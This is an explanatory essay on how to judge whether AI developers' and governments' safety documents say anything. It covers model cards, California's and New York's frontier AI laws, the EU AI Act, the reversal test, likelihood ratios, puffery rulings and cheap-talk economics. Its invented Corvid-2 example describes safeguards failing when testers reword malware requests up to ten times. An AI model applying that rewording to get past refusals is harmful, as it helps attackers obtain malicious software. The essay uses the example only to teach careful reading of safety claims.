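# How to tell whether corporate and government AI safety documents say anything

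## The documents and what a reader can ask of them

Companies that develop large AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models and the precautions they take. Governments publish documents on the same subject, from national strategies to official test results. Legislators, journalists, customers and researchers depend on these documents because few of them can run the tests themselves or see a company's internal records. They can, however, ask whether each statement should change what they believe. A statement is *informative* if its author would have been less likely to write it had the facts been different. "The model failed two of our nine tests" is informative, but a promise to innovate responsibly is not, because a company would make that promise whatever its test results were.

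### The kinds of document

A *model report* accompanies the release of a model and describes its capabilities, the developer's tests and the safeguards. Companies publish such reports under names such as "model card" and "system card". A recent example is Meta's *Safety & Preparedness Report* on its model Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a close reading of eight release documents from four companies, describes Meta's report as an argument in stages. Meta found that the model's skill in chemistry and biology probably reached a high-risk category, added several layers of safeguards, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. That last step is a *safety claim*, a claim that a risk is under control. The developer writes the report for the public, chooses the tests and decides how much outsiders take part.

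A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks usually set *thresholds*, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger some action. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023 and that twelve had done so by December 2025. Anthropic now has two, both of which it writes and amends itself. According to its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to meet the requirements of California law and other regulation, while the older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

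*Risk reports* assess the danger from a developer's systems at a given time, so they can cover models that only the developer's staff use. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment of internal use, by default every three months. The act exempts these summaries from the public-records law, so officials are the only outside readers.

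Governments write *strategies* for their own agencies and for industry. The guiding US strategy is still America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI by the think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that few concrete details have emerged about how the administration will carry out the plan's provisions on testing and research into AI control. It is up to legislators, the press and outside analysts such as CSIS to check these strategies.

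*Summit declarations* are negotiated among governments, or between governments and firms. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Readers can check how well the twenty signatories kept that promise against METR's count of twelve frameworks.

*Public registers* list the AI systems that public bodies use. California law, for example, requires the state's own Department of Technology to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose.

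Public testing institutes examine models that other organisations built. The British and American institutes, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote a joint report on OpenAI's model o1. The American centre has since made agreements to test models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS describes the federal scheme for such access as voluntary, so the testers still need the companies' consent.

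### How the model card grew

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in a 2018 preprint and a 2019 conference paper. They intended it as a document of about one page that would accompany a trained model and describe its intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the next step to Meta, which argued that a card on the model alone leaves out too much because risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. Meta then published 22 system cards on the software behind Facebook and Instagram.

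OpenAI used the form for a different purpose in its GPT-4 System Card of 2023, which explained why the company was releasing a model with known dangers. OpenAI listed the dangers, described its countermeasures and admitted that these were limited and in some cases brittle. For GPT-4o, it summarized its findings in a scorecard, where a "medium" for persuasion made the overall grade medium. For o1, it added a warning that its test results were a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability.

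Anthropic's 2025 card for the Claude 4 models ran to 124 pages, and later reports run to hundreds. Anthropic used part of the card to explain that it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which calls for those protections. Google split the material for Gemini 3 Pro across three documents. In the short model card, Google reports that the model reached no "Critical Capability Level", but a reader has to open a second document to learn what those levels are.

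Samadi concludes that a long report can hide as much as it shows, and that a good one lets an outsider follow the reasoning from test to threshold to safeguard to remaining risk. This is one scholar's judgement from a small set of documents, and readers may rank them differently. They can still use his criterion, because they can identify where a report leaves out a step.

### What the law now requires

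For years developers published all this voluntarily. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, changed that for *frontier developers*, those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, internal use and the security of model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.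 A system card that contains the required items counts as a transparency report.

The act specifies which subjects a developer must cover but lets the developer decide in how much depth. It sets no threshold of its own, and a company can meet the requirement on outside evaluators by reporting that it used none. The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not require chapters on bias or child safety.

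Developers may redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the nature of any redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader should therefore at least learn that something is missing and roughly what it is.

The act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists this exemption among the late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10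 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and critics have already alleged breaches.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity", and amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The two acts' rules on redaction and false statements are almost identical in wording, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each. New York's penalties are also higher than California's, at up to $1 million for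 a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to large developers that mislead, fail to publish, or depart from their own framework. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause does not name them.

Whether a promise is binding can depend on which document contains it. Anthropic's duty to comply with its published framework would probably not cover a commitment that appeared only in its voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would apply wherever they appeared.

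On 10 November 2026, New York opened the portal where large developers must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit for enforcement in AI cases, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The European Union relies more on documents that only the regulator sees. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. For the most advanced models, companies may also sign a Code of Practice as a way of meeting their duties. Signatories write a safety framework and submit a "Safety and Security Model Report" to the Commission's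 AI Office, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). This report is separate from the model reports that companies post online. The public gets only high-level summaries of it, and only when publication is needed to reduce risks. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information.

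European law on false statements targets what a provider tells the Commission. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a provider risks a fine if it answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The two American bans don't use the word "incomplete". The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026 (on the 29th according to Mondaq, or the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content a year after the duty to do so began.

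Europe's publication requirements have changed little since then. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains that a signatory's framework must describe who holds four responsibilities, from risk oversight to assurance. The provisions that began to apply on 2 December deal with intimate imagery and the marking of synthetic content, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). In the United States, no federal statute had displaced the state acts by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, though one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

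### Disclosure and assurance

These rules mostly require *disclosure*, meaning that a developer gives its own account of what it did. *Assurance* requires someone else, with access to the evidence and no stake in the answer, to confirm that account. Legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluation but dropped it from both acts, leaving only a duty to report how far outsiders were involved. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which requires independent compliance audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Such an audit can establish that a developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework was any good. New York has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate models and help the state review frameworks.

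The Commission has the strongest formal powers. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Until it evaluates models itself, European readers too depend on the developer's word. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others backed a November open letter to EU leaders, which argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

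### Five faults of a statement

Emptiness, vagueness and dishonesty are different faults in an official document, though people who distrust one tend to treat them as the same. An invented example helps to separate them. A developer tests its model, Corvid-2, with 400 requests for malicious software, and the model refuses 380. In a second round, the testers reword each request up to ten times, and the model complies at least once on 260 of the 400.

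"We take the misuse of Corvid-2 seriously" is *empty*. The developer would have written it whatever the tests had shown.

The statement "Corvid-2 generally refuses harmful requests" is *vague*. It would be false if the model complied with every harmful request, but it fits a refusal rate of 70% as well as one of 99%.

"Confidential tests show that Corvid-2 gives attackers no more help than last year's model" is *unverifiable*. It makes a definite comparison and may well be true, but a reader without the test records cannot check it. A regulator with the records could check it quickly, so this fault depends on who is reading.

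"Corvid-2 refused 95% of 400 requests for malicious software" is *misleading*. It is accurate for the first round, but a reader who doesn't know about the second will badly overrate the safeguard.

"No tester got Corvid-2 to write malicious software" is *false*.

A reader can skip an empty sentence, ask for a number in place of a vague one, and ask who has seen the records behind an unverifiable one. A misleading sentence is the hardest to catch from the page alone because nothing in it looks wrong, so the reader has to ask which other tests the developer ran. The American bans cover only false and misleading statements, so a cautious lawyer might well prefer a vague one. New York's "in detail" clause addresses vagueness most directly, but how much detail it requires will be unclear until the state begins to enforce it.

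A good document is also no evidence that a model is safe. The developer of Corvid-2 could publish both rounds in full, with every prompt and transcript, and most persistent criminals could still use the model. Another company might release a small, harmless spam filter with only half a page of boilerplate, from which a reader would learn almost nothing.

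## Testing a single statement: the reversal test and related tests

A quick way to find the empty sentences in a safety document is to turn each sentence into its opposite and ask whether anyone would say that. This *reversal test* comes from *Applause Lights* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

### How the reversal test works

Yudkowsky's example is "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI." The reader takes the sentence by itself, reverses it to "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI", and asks whether a speaker in the same position might say that. The reversal sounds bizarre, so the original is probably what any speaker would have said, and the listener learns nothing new from it. The reader then checks what follows, because Yudkowsky accepted that a truism can introduce a topic, stress the importance of a particular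 proposal or criticise one that is one-sided. If nothing specific follows, the sentence is probably an "applause light", which he named after the sign that tells a studio audience when to clap.

The denial has to be plain. "We test our models thoroughly" becomes "We do not test our models thoroughly", not "We never test anything", because an absurd opposite can make any sentence look empty. Each claim in a sentence needs its own denial. In "We care about security and we delayed this release by six weeks", only the second claim is informative.

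Yudkowsky ended the post with a mock speech made entirely of applause lights, about planning wisely, avoiding panic and respecting everyone's interests. One commenter had tried something similar at a graduation and gave up after about 15 seconds because people were laughing. Another imagined a favourite politician giving the mock speech and was embarrassed to notice himself nodding along. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a mechanical step helps because a listener who likes the speaker may not notice that a sentence is empty until he tries to deny it.

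The post came from an exchange at the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, where a speaker called for democratic, multinational development of AI. Yudkowsky asked him to compare two cases. In the first, a group of democratic republics builds an AI together, with the usual lobbying, and some interest groups do much better than others. In the second, rebel programmers build an AI in a basement and tell it to poll everyone in the world by mobile phone and do whatever the majority says. Yudkowsky asked which was more "democratic" and whether the speaker would feel safe with either. The speaker replied that the first sounded like a magazine editorial and the second like a Hollywood plot. He said he had in mind something like the Human Genome Project, but he did not know how interest groups would settle their conflicts within it. Yudkowsky concluded that the word "democratic" added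 nothing to the proposal, because a democracy needs some way of resolving disagreements, such as a vote, a legislature or even an AI that responds to voters, and the speaker had not proposed one.

The speaker, Cascio, objected in the comments that this account left out half of his answers. He had called both cases caricatures and said that the consortium's messy process would have critical benefits and the basement project important drawbacks. After "I don't know", he had added that the problem was unsolved and important. Yudkowsky conceded that the recording differed from his memory. Cascio also said that he had expected a half-hostile reception, because many people in the field liked to think of themselves as heroic rebels. If he was right about that, the call for democratic AI passes the reversal test, since some of those present would have defended the opposite. His sentence had content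 but was vague, and it took a follow-up question about the mechanism to reveal the vagueness.

### Measuring what a sentence rules out

Information theory puts a number on the idea that an expected message tells the receiver little. The *surprisal* of a statement *s*, in bits, is

surprisal(*s*) = −log₂ P(*s*)

where P(*s*) is the probability, before the reader opens the document, that the author would write *s*. A statement with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. A statement that the author was 99% certain to write has about 0.014 bits. The reversal test is a rough way of estimating P(*s*) without any data. If nobody would write the opposite, P(*s*) is probably close to 1 and the surprisal close to zero.

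In the early 1950s the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed a different measure, based on what a sentence means rather than how often people write it. On their account, the more possibilities a statement excludes, the more content it has. Suppose the developer of Corvid-2, the invented model from the previous section, runs three pass-or-fail tests, which have eight possible sets of results. "Corvid-2 passed all three tests" excludes seven of them. "Corvid-2 passed at least one test" excludes only the case where it failed all three. "Corvid-2 either passed or failed the malware test" excludes nothing. If all eight outcomes are equally probable, the statements contain 3 bits, about 0.19 bits and 0 bits respectively, calculated as −log₂ of the share of outcomes each leaves possible.

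Oddly, this measure assigns the most content to a contradiction, such as "Corvid-2 passed all three tests and failed one of them", because a contradiction excludes every possibility. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this, reasoning that a contradiction claims too much to be true. Their measure shows only how much a statement claims, so the reader still has to find out whether to believe it.

The two measures can also give different results for an honest sentence. "The model passed all nine tests" rules out many outcomes. But if a company publishes only the tests its models pass, a reader who knows this will expect the sentence, so its surprisal is low.

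Karl Popper made a related point about science in 1934. He held that a theory is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that it rules out some possible observation, and that a theory tells us more about the world the more it rules out. "Corvid-2 may sometimes produce harmful output" rules out nothing, because a year of harmless output would fit it as well as a disaster would. A result of 6% would, however, disprove "Corvid-2 will comply with fewer than 5% of the requests in this set". Popper used falsifiability to distinguish science from other kinds of thinking, and he did not regard everything else as nonsense. "We value human life" is meaningful even though no test of a model could count against it.

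### Careful and careless developers

A sentence can be surprising and rule out many possibilities but still be useless for judging safety. "Our safety team works on the fourteenth floor" would surprise most readers, and anyone with access to the building could check it, but it has no bearing on whether the team does good work.

What matters for safety is how much more readily a careful developer would write the sentence than a careless one. The *likelihood ratio* measures this:

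likelihood ratio = P(*s* | careful) ÷ P(*s* | careless)

The bar means "given that the developer is". To update a belief, the reader multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by the ratio.

The following numbers are illustrative. A reader initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, so the odds are 1 to 1. The developer writes "Safety is central to everything we do." Perhaps 99% of careful developers and 97% of careless ones would write that. The statement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02, which raises the reader's probability that the developer is careful from 50% to about 50.5%.

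Now suppose the developer writes "When we reworded the requests, our safeguards failed on 260 of 400, so we postponed the release." Perhaps 60% of careful developers would write this, but only 10% of careless ones, because a careless developer may never have tried rewording the requests or may have left out the result. The ratio is 6, which raises the reader's belief from 50% to about 86%. A more suspicious reader who started at 10% would end at 40%. The empty sentence would have moved that reader to only 10.2%.

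The arithmetic also explains why the reversal test works. If half of all developers are careful and 98% of developers write a certain sentence, then at least 96% of each group must write it, and the likelihood ratio cannot be higher than about 1.04. A sentence that practically everyone writes therefore barely helps distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A sentence that only some developers write can also be uninformative, as the fourteenth floor shows. So a sentence that fails the test is probably uninformative, but one that passes still needs a closer look.

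Adding more truisms doesn't help much either. Twenty sentences, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.02, would raise a 50% belief to about 60% if they were independent evidence. They aren't independent, because a company that has written one such sentence will usually write the other nineteen, whatever its habits.

A truism can be more informative when it is missing than when it is present. In the first example, 1% of careful developers and 3% of careless ones leave out the sentence about safety. A reader who notices the omission should lower their probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 25%. Such omissions are rare, but they are one reason to compare a document with its previous version and look for familiar sentences that are gone.

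Nobody knows the real percentages, so a reader can only guess whether a ratio is near 1, near 2 or near 10. The guess should account for how easily a careless developer could copy the sentence. If a developer could copy it with no effort or penalty and nobody can check it, economists call the message cheap talk, and the ratio moves towards 1. The reader also has to judge the developer separately from the model, because the admission about 260 failures is good evidence that the developer is careful but bad news about the model.

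### Objections to the reversal test

Some people do say the reverse. Commenters under *Applause Lights* pointed out that radical pacifists such as Gandhi won praise for refusing to weigh the risks and opportunities of war. Somebody who thinks intelligent machines are an abomination might refuse to weigh those of AI, and so might somebody who believes only AI can prevent an imminent catastrophe. So the reader has to choose the comparison group before applying the test, and ask whether anyone *in the author's position* would say the opposite. "We must balance risks and benefits" is empty in the safety framework of a company that sells AI, but it would be a change of position for a campaigner who had always demanded a total ban.

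A truism can also serve as a reminder. One commenter said he would take the mock speech as an honest attempt to remind people of obvious things, because people who fully intend to stay calm do panic. Pilots' checklists work the same way. A safety framework also has readers inside the company, and "stop the test if the model leaves the sandbox" may be useful to an engineer who already knows it. But a reminder to be careful doesn't help an outsider estimate a risk.

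Truisms may also show whose side the speaker is on. A commenter compared two lines from American politics, about giving children the *tools* or the *values* they need for the 21st century. Nobody opposes either, but another commenter could guess from the first that the speaker would spend more on mathematics and science teaching, and from the second that he would fund religious programmes. Seven years after the post, leaders in AI signed an open letter on the subject. Someone else noted that it closely resembled the mock speech, though he considered it a milestone for AI safety. Readers of the bland letter still learned who was willing to sign it.

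This is a strong objection, and the likelihood ratio can account for it. When few companies mention catastrophic risk, a company that mentions it reveals something about itself. Once all its competitors use the same phrase, the ratio falls back towards 1. Readers of company documents are mostly in the second situation, though a company's first statement on a subject deserves more attention than later ones.

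What counts as obvious also depends on the audience and the date. One commenter pointed out that an audience new to a subject may learn something even from an applause light. Another, writing years after the post, no longer thought the mock speech was empty, because he could imagine the leaders of certain countries giving a very different one. A reader therefore has to apply the test for a particular audience and time, and may get a different result ten years later.

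The reversal test has another weakness, which matters more for safety documents than for speeches. It compares a statement with its denial, but the usual alternative to a statement is silence. For example, a company might write "An outside laboratory tested the model for six weeks before release." Few companies would volunteer "No outside laboratory tested the model", so the sentence appears to fail the test. But it is informative, because many companies could not truthfully write it. A company that had no outside test would leave the subject out unless a law required it to report the fact. A reader who finds that nobody would assert the denial should therefore also ask whether some authors would have said nothing.

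Finally, an unverifiable statement can pass the reversal test. The earlier claim about confidential tests of Corvid-2 has a sensible opposite, which a company might publish, but readers can't use the reversal test to find out whether those tests took place.

### Words of praise and possible disproof

In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been thinking of George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language" (1946). Orwell complained about political words, such as "democracy", that people use mainly to praise or condemn. He wrote that "democracy" had no agreed definition and that people resisted attempts to give it one, because the defenders of every kind of regime wanted to keep using it. Yudkowsky's post includes an extreme case from 1981, when an interviewer from *Time* asked Argentina's president, Roberto Viola, a former army commander, how soon the country would return to democratic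 government. Viola said he thought it was already within a democratic system, but added, "Some factors are still missing, like the expression of the people's will".

Safety documents have their own such words, including "responsible", "robust", "trustworthy" and "appropriate". Orwell's complaint suggests testing such a word by replacing it with a definition that the author's own product could fail to meet. For example, "Corvid-2 has robust safeguards" might become "Ten paid experts spent 200 hours trying to get malicious software out of Corvid-2, and none succeeded." "Robust" is a harmless abbreviation if the document supports some such replacement, but it expresses only approval if every replacement would go beyond what the author has said.

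Following Popper, a reader can ask of any sentence what observation would show it to be false. A recount of the transcripts could disprove "Corvid-2 refused 380 of 400 requests". It is hard to say what would disprove "Corvid-2 generally refuses harmful requests", because "generally" has no fixed lower limit. Almost any change to any safeguard would keep "We continue to improve our safeguards" true. Sometimes a developer states a *falsification condition* in advance, which is a result that would make it withdraw its conclusion.

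### Vague claims in court

American judges sort statements in a similar way when investors sue a company for fraud. They call a claim *puffery* if it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and investors can't win damages over it. In *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, Polek (2026) counts about 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, roughly 8% of the federal total, many of them about exaggerated claims for a company's technology.

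In *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on one of these suits. GitLab sells a platform that companies use to write software and check its security. The investors alleged that GitLab misled them between June 2023 and June 2024 about its AI features, its customers' reactions, its competitive position and the effect of a price rise. GitLab's shares fell by about 21% after one set of results and about 5% after another.

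The court asked whether anyone could measure or verify each statement. It classed "We feel good about our ability to compete" as puffery, along with the belief that GitLab was positioned as the leading platform of its kind. It treated the statement that customers already had 14 AI features available as a specific fact about the present. But it classed as puffery an executive's remark that he thought the 14 features made GitLab unique and were "a big differentiation". Although the features can be counted, there is no way to measure whether they are a big differentiation.

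The investors had not shown that any of the checkable statements was false. One former employee said that an executive had exaggerated the company's AI capabilities, but this accusation was too vague, because the former employees' accounts did not identify any feature that fell short. The court dismissed the complaint and allowed the investors to amend it.

Many of the statements that the court classed as puffery began with "I think" or "we feel". In *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), writing as lawyers advising companies, call such qualifiers an effective defensive tool. "We believe that our safeguards are sufficient" is true as long as the company believes it. A reader can cross out "we believe" and look for evidence that supports the rest. Sometimes the phrase is an honest sign of uncertainty, and then the document should explain what the company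 is uncertain about.

Another ruling from 2025 suggests how a technical term can make a claim easier to test. Investors in General Motors sued over statements about the driverless cars of its subsidiary Cruise. According to Pao and colleagues, a federal court in Michigan dismissed the claims about "fully driverless" cars but let those about "Level 4 autonomy" go ahead. The Society of Automotive Engineers defines Level 4, so a court could in principle check whether the cars met the criteria. Pao and colleagues present "fully driverless" as an example of puffery. The case is weaker evidence about puffery than about defined terms, though, because Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025) attributes the dismissal to the investors' failure to adequately allege that the words misled them into thinking that no human had any input.

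Pao and colleagues expect companies to respond by describing their AI in broader and less precise terms. That would protect them in court but make their documents less useful. The doctrine doesn't protect them completely, though. The court in the GitLab case noted that even optimism can be grounds for a suit if it concerns a specific part of the business that the speaker knows is doing badly. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a company may be liable for fraud if it wins investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

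Courts also pay attention to exactly what a sentence compares. Investors accused Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of misleading them about the safety of its driving technology. The appeals court read Musk as claiming that a driver *with* the technology is safer than a driver without it, not that the technology is safer than a human driver. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the investors lost. The ruling was not about puffery, but model reports need the same close reading. "Safer" in a model report may mean safer than last year's model, a competitor's model or the same model without its filters.

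All these cases concern what products can do. Polek suggests that the key economic question is whether a rational investor would use a statement to update a valuation. Someone interested in safety could ask whether a rational reader would use it to update an estimate of risk, and the answer may differ. For example, a sentence about a failed safety test might matter a great deal to the public even if it has little effect on the share price.

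Safety statements are now reaching the courts as well. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Associated Press, 2026). The allegations concern what the company left out at least as much as what it said. It is an open question whether courts will treat a sentence such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery when the plaintiff is a state and the harm is physical.

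### The tests applied to company statements

In its report on Muse Spark, Meta describes its safeguards and then judges the remaining risk acceptable. This statement fails the reversal test because no company releases a model and announces that the remaining risk is unacceptable. Developers are also unlikely to leave the statement out, since even a careless one has every reason to include it. "Acceptable" is also one of Orwell's words of approval. Readers can check the surrounding pages for a stated level of risk. Without one, no observation could show that the judgement was wrong.

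Earlier in its argument, Meta reports that the model's skill in chemistry and biology probably reached a high-risk category before the company added those safeguards. Other companies do say the opposite about their models, so the statement passes the reversal test. It is also bad news for Meta, and a careless developer would have been less likely to look for it or publish it. "Probably" weakens the statement a little, but the definition of the category matters more because it determines which test results would count against the finding.

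Google's statement that Gemini 3 Pro reached no Critical Capability Level also passes the reversal test. Whether anything could disprove it depends on definitions in another document. The statement does less well on the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of careful developers would report this result for a model of the same strength, and 80% of careless ones would, because weak tests find less. The report would then lower a reader's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to about 47%. To learn much from the statement, a reader needs to know how hard Google tried to bring out the model's abilities.

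Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As a description of the model, this statement has almost no content in Bar-Hillel and Carnap's sense, because the model could be on either side of the threshold. It is also hard to disprove without internal records showing that Anthropic had ruled the danger out. Yet it passes the reversal test easily, since any developer would prefer to write "we have ruled this out". It also came with stricter protections for the model, which a careless developer would have wanted to avoid. A sceptic could reply that hints of dangerous power make a product look impressive. That lowers the ratio somewhat, but probably not to 1.

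OpenAI warned that its test results for o1 were a lower bound on the risk. This is close to a truism, because a model that does something in a test can do at least that much, and better prompting might always bring out more. Hardly any expert would claim the opposite. The warning is still useful to readers who would otherwise take the results as the limit of what the model can do. It was also more informative when other developers left it out than it would be if they all copied it. Readers would have learned more if OpenAI had said which kinds of prompting it had not tried.

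Promises in safety frameworks need slightly different handling because they concern future conduct. Under the rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, a model that crosses the weapons threshold must have the stricter protections. The rule has content because it forbids releasing a model above the threshold without those protections. No company would announce that it planned such a release, but a company could easily publish a framework without committing itself to any particular protection. An outsider may be able to see which protections a released model has, but needs the test results to know whether the model crossed the threshold.

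## Why organisations publish text that carries little information

Companies and governments pay skilled people to write sentences that fail these tests. Economists mostly attribute this to the author's incentives, and sociologists to the organisation's need to look well run. Some vagueness also has legitimate reasons, such as real uncertainty.

### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled cheap talk, which means messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. In their model, the sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. They found that once each side has adapted to the other, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

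Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and readers consider every score equally likely. Readers want to trust the model exactly as much as it deserves. The developer wants 10 points more trust than that, because trust brings customers, but not 40 more, because customers would then rely on the model too heavily and cause a scandal. If readers believed exact scores, a developer whose model scored 60 would claim 70. Readers would learn to subtract 10, the developer would add another 10, and soon nobody would believe the figures.

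Two vague messages can still be credible, however. Readers take "our model has some weaknesses" to mean a score below 30 and "our model is safe" to mean a score above 30, so they give the developer 15 or 65 points of trust, the midpoint of each range. A developer with a score of exactly 30 would like 40 points, which is 25 away from either response, so it has no preference between the messages. Developers below 30 prefer to say the model has some weaknesses and those above 30 prefer to say it is safe, so none has a reason to lie.

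In this example, the largest possible number of ranges is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 100

where *b* is the number of extra points the developer wants. If *b* is 2, there can be five ranges. If it is 5, there can be three, and if it is 10, only two. Once *b* reaches 25, the only range is the whole scale, so the developer's words tell readers nothing. Economists call this outcome *babbling*. Crawford and Sobel concluded more generally that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such ranges exist, but corrected it and confirmed the theorem.

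In the example with two messages, the flattering one covers 70 points of the scale and the modest one only 30, so an admission of weakness narrows down the truth more than a reassurance does. Babbling can also occur however closely the two sides' interests match, because a developer has no reason to write carefully if readers ignore everything it writes.

Safety documents aren't pure cheap talk, since developers have reputations to lose and American law now penalises some false statements. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models senders who can use both cheap talk and messages that are costly to falsify. As that cost shrinks, the model becomes almost identical to pure cheap talk, which suggests that a nominal fine would do little to make exact claims believable.

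### Verifiable disclosure and unravelling

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose an outside laboratory has scored the safeguards of four developers, giving Alder 90, Birch 50, Cedar 40 and Dogwood 30. Readers know the four scores but not which developer earned which. Each developer can publish the laboratory's certificate of its score or say nothing.

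If all four are silent, readers rate each at the average, 52.5. Alder can do better by publishing its score of 90. Readers then rate the other three at their average of 40, so Birch publishes its 50. The average of the remaining two is 35, so Cedar publishes its 40. Dogwood gains nothing from silence, because readers can work out that its score is 30. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

The same reasoning applies to statements that are true but vague. If Cedar wrote only that it had scored "at least 30", a sceptical reader would assume 30, since Cedar could have proved a higher score if it had one. Similarly, a reader told that a model refused "more than 80%" of harmful requests might start by assuming 81%.

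Unravelling often fails in practice, as Dranove and Jin (2010) found in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review that focuses on healthcare, education and finance. One obstacle is cost. Suppose publishing a certificate costs a developer the equivalent of 12 points in fees, staff time and secrets that competitors could use. Alder would still publish, but Birch would end up with 38, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent, so the process stops and three of the four scores remain hidden.

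Another obstacle, described by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye in 1985, is that some sellers have no information to disclose. Suppose a reader meets one of the four developers without knowing which, and there is an even chance that the laboratory never tested that developer. Alder or Birch would publish a score if it had one. Cedar or Dogwood would stay silent and pass as untested. The reader would rate a silent developer at about 47, which is higher than the true score of either Cedar or Dogwood. This problem is serious for AI because outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that disliked a test result from one that never ran the test.

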